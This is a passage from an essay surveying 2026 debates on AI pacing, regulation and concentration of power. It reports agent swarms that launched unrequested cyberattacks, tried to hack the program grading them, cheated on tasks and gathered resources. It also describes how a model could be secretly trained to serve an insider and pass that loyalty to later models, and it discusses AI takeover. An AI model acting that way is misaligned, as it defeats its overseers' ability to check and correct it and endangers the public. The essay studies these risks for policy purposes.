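Karpf (2026) shares Sacks's distrust of Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he observes that Amodei wants to slow down a race that his own company is winning. Karpf agrees that competition for money makes AI more dangerous, but he doesn't think the industry should regulate itself. Unlike Sacks, he wants stronger public control.

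Amodei had answered the general charge in August, when, according to Fortune (2026), he said that the effect of regulation "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of" and that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies. His own plan can reasonably be judged the same way. A single law could easily contain both rules that slow only the leading companies, which give smaller ones time to catch up, and rules that every newcomer must satisfy before it can train a model, which protect the leaders.

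Sacks prefers product liability, which lets people sue when a product harms them, to government approval, which would give an official the power to decide who may build AI. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks also told the companies to slow down without asking for anything in return. Liability works well when the maker can pay for the damage, as with a faulty medical chatbot, but poorly when a disaster costs more than the company is worth. It cannot work if nobody is left to bring a lawsuit.

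### Taking power with loyal machines

Developing technology quickly could also put a few people in charge. In "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025), published by Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize a state. Coups have always needed many people to cooperate. In August 1991, the Soviet hardliners who detained Mikhail Gorbachev had tanks in Moscow and, as Bostrom notes, at one point all three nuclear briefcases. Their coup collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. If AI replaced soldiers and officials, coup leaders might not face such refusals.

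Davidson and colleagues describe three things that would make such a coup easier:

- Open loyalty. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey the head of state instead of the law.
- Secret loyalty. Someone at an AI company could train a model to serve them while it appears to serve its users. If that model then helps to build later ones, it could pass the loyalty on, eventually to systems that an army buys.
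- Exclusive access. A few people might have sole use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

The speed of progress matters most for exclusive access. If AI capability doubles every year, a company with a six-month lead has systems about 1.4 times as capable as its nearest rival's. If AI speeds up research so much that capability doubles every month, the same lead makes its systems 64 times as capable. Capability can't be measured this neatly, but a small lead could become decisive before courts or legislators reacted.

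An AI system that did exactly what its owner wanted would be ideal for carrying out a coup, so this danger doesn't require misaligned AI. The plotters would also face a risk, because AI powerful enough to seize a country for them might keep it. Davidson and colleagues recommend training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, letting outside experts check for hidden loyalties, and ensuring that no single official controls all of an army's AI. These measures depend on someone who can inspect the systems and does not answer to the person giving the orders.

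### Who agreed to this?

A few people can make decisions on everyone's behalf without staging a coup. *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (Torres, 2026) argues that AI companies talk about respecting democracy while deploying extremely dangerous technology without the public's consent.

Lovely adds that companies ask the wrong question when they do consult the public. Anthropic and a nonprofit once asked about 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles that guide Claude, but the company decided what to do with the answers, and nobody asked whether it should build such systems at all. Lovely argues that a democratic process would have to start with that question, perhaps through a citizens' assembly or a referendum. Amodei told CBS in September that he favoured some kind of joint oversight by democratic governments, though he said it would take years. Lovely compares him to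 an entrepreneur who invents nuclear weapons and is merely open to governments having a say in their use.

Lovely is confident that no public would vote to build AI that replaces human labour. The polls are less clear, since far more Americans in CBS News' September survey wanted companies to slow down than to stop. A national vote would also leave out most of the people AI will affect. Asking all of them would require a worldwide institution, and Thiel would object to that too, at least if it had the power to enforce the result.

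### Comparing the dangers

Both restraint and speed can concentrate power mildly or severely:

| | Rules that favour big companies | World government with total surveillance | A race with few rules | An AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds power? | A few companies and their regulator | One government | A few companies | One person or a small group |
| Can people remove them? | Yes, through elections and courts | Only if the government allows it | Yes, while states can still enforce their laws | Probably not, if machines do the enforcing |
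| Can people reverse the arrangement? | Usually, though it may take decades | With great difficulty, and no help from outside | Less easily as companies grow richer | Perhaps never, unless other countries help |

A captured regulator is clearly the least serious of these dangers. Voters might overpay for AI for many years, but they would keep the power to change the law, so it makes little sense to risk a coup to avoid regulatory capture.

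The severe outcomes of a coup and of a world government formed by agreement are about equally bad, but a coup is the more urgent danger. A world government would need the consent of the United States, China and many other countries. They would negotiate for years, mostly in public, and any of them could walk out. A single group could carry out a coup, possibly in secret and within days.

Thiel's world state could come from racing ahead with technology as easily as from holding it back. Bostrom says that, as far as his hypothesis is concerned, one superpower could provide the necessary global governance by becoming dominant enough to impose it on everyone else. A country that won a race to superintelligence might do this, and then forbid all others to build their own.

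### Which facts would tip the balance?

The answer depends largely on how much it costs to build dangerous AI. If it takes an enormous data centre, inspectors need to watch only a limited number of buildings, not everyone's keystrokes. Bostrom suggests something similar for biotechnology, where a few closely monitored companies would make DNA to order so that laboratories wouldn't need their own machines. High costs also strengthen the case for restraint because few groups can afford to compete, so an unregulated race would leave power in very few hands. If anyone could train a dangerous system on a home computer, restraint would require something much closer to the Panopticon, and Thiel's warning would be far more persuasive.

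Secrecy helps people who are plotting to seize power. A company that hides its best model from the public, its own staff and the government has the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear. Requiring companies to disclose what their systems can do would reduce this danger without slowing technology down. But restraint can increase secrecy if it applies only to products on sale. A pause on commercial AI that let a classified military programme continue would leave the most powerful systems with the people who already command the army.

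A similar problem arises when governments limit who may use the best models. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that Sacks opposed such limits because they could weaken America in its competition with China. The limits would also increase the advantage of whoever still had access. But if the models could help people make biological weapons, wider access would bring the world closer to Bostrom's type 1 vulnerability.

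The same trade-off applies to open models, which anyone can download and run. If they stay within a few months of the best private systems, and progress is slow enough that a few months matter little, no small group will have a decisive advantage. But developers can't recall a model that thousands of people have copied, even if it turns out to be dangerous. Open models also don't make everyone equally powerful. Someone with a laptop might run one copy of a small model, while a company with a large data centre runs a million copies of a better one. Spreading power more evenly would also require distributing chips more widely.

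## Can a society keep both control and progress?

Hardly anyone wants either total surveillance or an unchecked race. Several proposals try to keep people in charge while preserving as much of AI's benefits as possible. Some would limit the speed of AI development or the kinds of AI that companies may build. Others would change the order in which technologies arrive, or delay only irreversible choices. All of them raise the questions of what progress people would give up, who would enforce the limits, and what would happen if a rival refused.

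| Proposal | Progress people give up | Who enforces it | If a rival refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing | Months, perhaps a year or two | Evaluators inside companies, and governments | The leader can slow down only until its lead runs out |
| Prohibiting superintelligence | Whatever only superintelligence could achieve, until people lift the ban | Governments, probably through an international authority | Sanctions or, in the strictest version, military force |
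| Limiting the kind of AI | Whatever needs highly autonomous general systems | Governments, through limits on computing power and liability law | Restricted systems may lose the competition |
| Building defences first | Very little | Hardly anyone needs to | The defences still work |
| Postponing irreversible choices | Space settlement and other permanent changes | Nearly all states together | One defector could decide for everyone |

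### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a slowdown would need, since competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They did not call for a slowdown itself.

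In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for a slowdown. Amodei worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building the next AI. He was also worried by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and tried to hack the program that graded their work. He feared that a more capable swarm could hijack computers across the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

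Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous AI was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers have something to study. He believes that if developers spent even an extra year or two on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

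Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a possible law for frontier companies in November:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use it internally.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block a release or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, as supervisors do at some banks.
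- A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait.
- Companies could not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic is trying out a shorter wait of 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, and that the wait could grow. Parekh's *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026) adds that Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model from November until at least January and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Amodei calls these steps experiments and makes no permanent commitment to them.

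### How much time would it buy?

A 60-day wait for each new model delays research by much less than 60 days, because researchers keep working with the previous one. Suppose a new model would make research 20% faster. It would do 60 days of the old model's work in 50, so the wait delays research by ten days. If the new model would double the speed of research, the delay is 30 days.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use a simulation to find that a 14-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 37 days. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's six-week training delay would gain only two or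 three days.

These estimates agree partly because they come from the same model, by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland writes for. Lifland also says they are very uncertain, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of three or more for a 60-day wait to gain the year or two that Amodei wants. The AI Futures Project has discussed a much longer wait, in which companies could use only models at least nine months old for AI research.

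In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the industry to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the September essay, he thought Amodei was proposing to slow down to about 50 km/h. After reading about the 14 days, he thinks the proposed speed is closer to 85 km/h. He thinks the driver should stop.

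### Who would check?

An outsider could fairly easily check whether a developer has observed a waiting period. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests that developers send an auditor a "hash" of each new version of a model, a short code computed from the exact numbers that make up the model. The wait starts when the auditor receives the hash. If the developer later changes the model, the hash no longer matches. Until the wait is over, the developer may use the model only for safety testing, except in an emergency that the auditor approves. The weak point is deciding which models are capable enough to need a wait, because a company could understate what a model can do, though the proposal includes a penalty for doing so.

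Checking a whole industry is harder. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) points out that companies haven't agreed on what "paced" development means, and that the science of verifying it is young. Companies might also need the government's permission to cooperate, since antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. President Trump showed no interest in September. According to Amodei, the White House has since recommended embedded evaluators for the whole industry, but that is much easier than holding back a profitable model.

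China rejected Amodei's AI slowdown plan almost immediately. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the September essay also asked Washington not to sell powerful chips to China. It is hard to persuade a rival to slow down voluntarily while also withholding chips to slow its progress. Singer thinks Beijing may reconsider if Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models.

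If China keeps refusing, the United States can slow down only as far as its lead allows. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that this lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A 126-day delay would use up a third to two-thirds of it. Lifland believes making superintelligence safe will take many years, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to reach a deal with China. If China is determined to race anyway, he would want the United States to resume research as slowly as it can without losing. Amodei still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable.

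### Letting citizens set the pace

Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, agrees that companies are proceeding without enough care. But Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", thinks sincere worry has become mixed with self-interest and elitism. In his account, people tell themselves flattering stories about their motives, and competition can make any person, company or country grandiose. He therefore rejects the idea that AI will be safe in the right hands.

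A waiting period is no less effective when the motives behind it are mixed, but mixed motives are a reason not to let Anthropic decide when it has waited long enough. Goertzel has long preferred AI that many people develop without central control, which would make pacing harder because more developers would have to agree to it.

If AI companies shouldn't regulate themselves, as Karpf also argues, somebody else has to set the pace of AI development. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and national governments. Hélène Landemore is a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang was Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs.

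The race has been compared to a stag hunt, a problem in game theory that goes back to Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. Every hunter would rather share the stag, so each will stay as long as they trust the others to stay. Grace's game has the same structure when the chance of catastrophe is between 45% and 90%, but if leaders think the chance is lower, trusting each other is not enough to keep them from racing.

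According to Landemore and Tang, hunters in this position need a way to check on each other and a witness they all believe. Evaluators who work for the AI companies and apply those companies' standards can't reassure a competitor, let alone a foreign government.

A world assembly chosen by lot would partly answer the objection that nobody asked the public. But a random sample of 1,000 people from around the world would include about 180 from India, 170 from China and only 40 or so from the United States, so it would be hard to persuade the US government to obey the assembly. Chinese members might also be afraid to contradict their government. France tried a national version in 2019, when 150 citizens chosen by lot began to draft climate measures. President Macron had promised to pass their proposals on "without filter", but his government later dropped or weakened many of them. A world assembly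 would have even less power over the governments it advised.

### Prohibition until conditions are met

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". More than 100,000 people have signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

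Companies could go on developing weaker AI under this ban, so people would keep many of the benefits. But the statement does not specify how many scientists make a consensus, who measures public support, or in which countries. Developers also can't always predict what a new model will be able to do, so a company could train a superintelligence while believing it was below the limit.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers grow AI systems through training and can't choose what those systems will end up wanting. They expect any superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone, so they would stop AI development much earlier. They suggest making it illegal to own more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and banning the publication of research that would make AI training more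 efficient. They say that if a country built a forbidden data centre and ignored all warnings, other countries would have to be willing to destroy it, even at the risk of war.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reviews the summer's incidents, in which swarms of agents cooperated to cheat on tasks and gain resources. The incidents are good evidence that developers can't reliably control what their systems try to do, but much weaker evidence that every superintelligence would kill everyone, which is the claim that would justify going to war.

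People with less extreme views have also begun to favour a pause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Christiano has argued with Yudkowsky for years, usually as the more hopeful of the two.

Force may not stop a determined country. In 1981 Israeli jets destroyed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor, and Iraq responded with a larger, secret programme. A data centre for training frontier AI is harder to hide than such a programme, as long as training needs so many chips that the site uses as much electricity as a city. But a government is unlikely to bomb a data centre in a country that can retaliate with nuclear weapons unless it believes the alternative is extinction.

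### Limits on the kind of AI

Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist who runs the Future of Life Institute, thinks people can have most of what they want from AI without building systems that replace them. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he distinguishes three properties:

- Autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal over many steps without supervision.
- Generality, the ability to do many different kinds of task.
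- Intelligence, meaning high skill at those tasks.

Aguirre considers a system dangerous when it is highly autonomous, general and intelligent, because it can then do whatever a person can without a person's help. AlphaFold, by contrast, is very skilled, but only at one job. A self-driving car is autonomous but can't write a letter. The chatbots of early 2025 had some generality and intelligence but could do little on their own.

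He would limit computing power to 10<sup>27</sup> operations for training a model and 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second for running one. A secret training run that obeyed the second limit would need about four months to reach the first, giving inspectors some time to find it. Companies whose systems combined all three properties would have to pay for any harm, whether or not they had been careless, and their executives could be personally liable. Systems missing at least one of these properties would face lighter rules.

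Mustafa Suleyman proposed something similar in an essay in November 2025. His "humanist superintelligence" would far exceed people in fields such as medicine or clean energy but would stay within limits and serve human purposes. He mentions a Microsoft system that correctly diagnosed about 85% of a set of difficult published cases. Doctors correctly diagnosed about 20%, but they worked without the books and colleagues they would normally consult. A system like this could save many lives even if it could not run a company.

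People would lose most in research that no single specialised system can do. That research involves deciding which diseases to study, noticing an odd result in a neighbouring field and planning the next five years of experiments. AI that did all of this could speed up science more than AI that only advised people, and it would need all three properties.

The main objection to restricting AI systems is that unrestricted ones will outcompete them. In "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs" (2016), the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argues that an AI that acts for itself has two advantages. It doesn't have to wait for a person, which matters in a business such as share trading, and it can learn faster by choosing its own experiments. Turning an adviser into an agent may take very little work. In 2023 hobbyists did it by writing short programs that carried out a chatbot's suggestions on a computer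 and sent back the results. These agents were unreliable only because the underlying chatbots made mistakes.

Liability could remove some of this advantage. Suppose an autonomous system would save a company $50 million a year but has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, so a company that had to pay for all of it would choose the restricted system. A company worth $2 billion can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is $20 million a year and it would take the risk. The law would have to make companies insure against the full damage.

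Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, questions whether general agents have much advantage. In "Reframing Superintelligence" (2019), he argues that many specialised AI services could do the same work, including AI research, while people choose the goals. This would keep more of the benefits than one adviser with a human assistant. But someone has to coordinate the services, and competition would encourage companies to give that job to AI too.

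These replies work better within a country than between countries. A court can make every company in its territory buy insurance, but it can't make a foreign army do so. A general who doesn't trust an autonomous system to obey orders has some reason not to use it, but perhaps not enough if the other side is already winning with one.

### Building the defences first

People could choose the order in which technologies arrive without stopping any of them. They would speed up technologies that protect them and slow down dangerous ones, so that the protection is ready in time. Bostrom named this idea "differential technological development" in 2002.

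Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, extended this idea in "My techno-optimism" (2023). His "defensive accelerationism", or d/acc, favours technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, such as better vaccines, clean indoor air and secure software. He wants defences that people can use without a central authority, so that protecting the world doesn't require someone powerful enough to rule it.

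Clean air shows how this could work. Suppose terrorists release a virus and each infected person infects three others. Nine-tenths of infections happen indoors, and filters or ultraviolet lamps would prevent three-quarters of those. Each person would then infect 3 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25), or about 0.98 others, and the outbreak would die out. Starting from 100 cases, and ignoring immunity, the numbers would be:

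| Buildings with clean air | People each case infects | New cases in the tenth round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5.9 million |
| Half | 1.99 | 96,000 |
| All | 0.98 | 78 |

Suppose small groups will be able to make such a virus in five years, but builders need eight years to equip every building. The world would be exposed for three years. If governments paid to finish the work two years sooner and delayed the most dangerous virus research by one year, the defence would be ready just in time, and the rest of biology could continue.

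This plan also works best if a rival refuses to cooperate. A country can clean its own air without anyone's permission, and the filters work just as well against a foreign virus. Some rules would still help, such as ventilation standards for new buildings. The plan would cost money and slightly delay some research.

Cleaning the air in every building would not stop a virus that spreads much more easily. If each case infected 12 others, as measles can, it would reduce that number only to 3.9. Other defences can help attackers as well as defenders. According to Parekh, Anthropic's models did much of the work of finding more than 18,000 security problems in the company's own systems. Attackers can use the same skill to find weaknesses in other people's systems, so the benefit depends on whether defenders find and fix them first.

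Buterin accepts that defensive technology might not be enough if superintelligence arrives very soon. Air filters, for example, wouldn't protect anyone from a superintelligence that could invent a different attack. In January 2025 he suggested, as a fallback, that large AI chips should need weekly signatures from three international bodies to keep running. The bodies could then cut the world's AI computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. They could only stop all the chips at once, so they couldn't favour one company. The plan would work only once almost every powerful chip in the world required these signatures.

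### Postponing only what nobody can undo

Many people could accept rapid progress in medicine and energy if it left the most important choices open. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe from existential risks and then take time to work out what kind of future it wants, a stage he calls the "long reflection". Ordinary life and science would continue, but nobody would permanently change human nature or settle the galaxy until the arguments were much clearer. The philosopher William MacAskill, who helped develop the idea, discusses it in *What We Owe the Future* (2022).

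Waiting would sacrifice very little of the distant future. Because the universe is expanding, galaxies gradually move out of reach, and Ord estimates that humanity loses about one five-billionth of them each year. A reflection of 1,000 years would therefore lose 0.00002% of them. People alive today would lose nothing from a delay in settling other galaxies, but a delay in cures would harm them greatly, so it matters that the reflection covers only irreversible choices.

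It is less clear who could make everybody wait. If one group launched a probe towards Alpha Centauri at half the speed of light, it would arrive in under nine years, and no police force could catch it. Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that a long reflection would need a powerful world government, which might itself become permanent. MacAskill also doubts that a full long reflection is likely. He suggests aiming for a world that keeps many options open and lets different societies try different ways of living.

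### Dividing space

People and AI systems might agree more easily if they controlled different places. Bentham's Bulldog proposes a compromise that would leave people in charge of the solar system and let AI systems decide what happens elsewhere. The Sun is one of at least 100 billion stars in the Milky Way, so the AI systems would give up very little of the galaxy. People would still have access to the Sun's output, which is nearly 20 trillion times the world's current energy use.

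Shulman and Bostrom make a similar point about beings who could enjoy resources far more than people do. If those beings received 99.99% of everything and humans kept the remaining 0.01%, total welfare would be almost as high as if the beings had it all, and people could still be extremely rich. Successionists who mainly want as much intelligence or happiness in the universe as possible would therefore gain little if those beings took the Earth as well.

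People couldn't enforce the agreement, so they could rely on it only if they knew that the AI systems would keep their promises anyway. To know that, they would already have to have solved much of the alignment problem. The division also leaves people no say in what happens to minds elsewhere, although someone who would object to slavery on Earth has the same reason to object to it around another star.

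Giving away the rest of the universe would be one of the most irreversible choices people could make, so on Ord's view they should wait until after the long reflection. In the meantime, they could let AI systems explore and build in space under terms that later generations could change.

### How temporary arrangements end

A society that accepts any of these limits for a time needs a way to end them. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that a pause would probably become permanent. On this account, rapid progress depends on investment, which depends on momentum. If a pause frightened investors, AI would enter a long "winter" and the industry might struggle to restart.

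Funding for AI collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, but investors returned each time. A modern pause could last much longer than anyone intended, but it need not be permanent, especially if companies could still sell their existing systems. Pacing carries less of this risk than a general halt because research continues.

Expiry dates help, but legislators often renew temporary measures. Britain introduced an income tax in 1799 to pay for the war against France. The tax still formally expires every April, and Parliament renews it each time. The US Congress set several of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, then extended them repeatedly.

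It matters what happens to a power or a ban if nobody agrees to renew it. An inspector's right to enter data centres and an AI system's authority to run a power grid should probably expire by default, because people then recover the power they gave away. Automatic expiry is more dangerous for a ban on superintelligence. If a divided parliament let the ban lapse for a month, someone might build a system that no later vote could remove. Legislators could instead keep the ban until they voted to lift it, but review its conditions every few years and regularly replace the people who enforce it.

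The conditions for lifting the ban also need numbers, or at least a named body to interpret them. "Strong public buy-in" could mean 55% support in one country or 80% worldwide. Companies could meet a low threshold with an advertising campaign, and the ban might never end if every government has a veto. Legislators would do better to choose a threshold before anyone knows which company would profit from lifting the ban.

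MacAskill sees a paradox here. A society that wants to keep its options open may have to make a few rules, such as those protecting free speech and the right to leave, very hard to change. Otherwise, the first group to gain enough power could close off all the other options.
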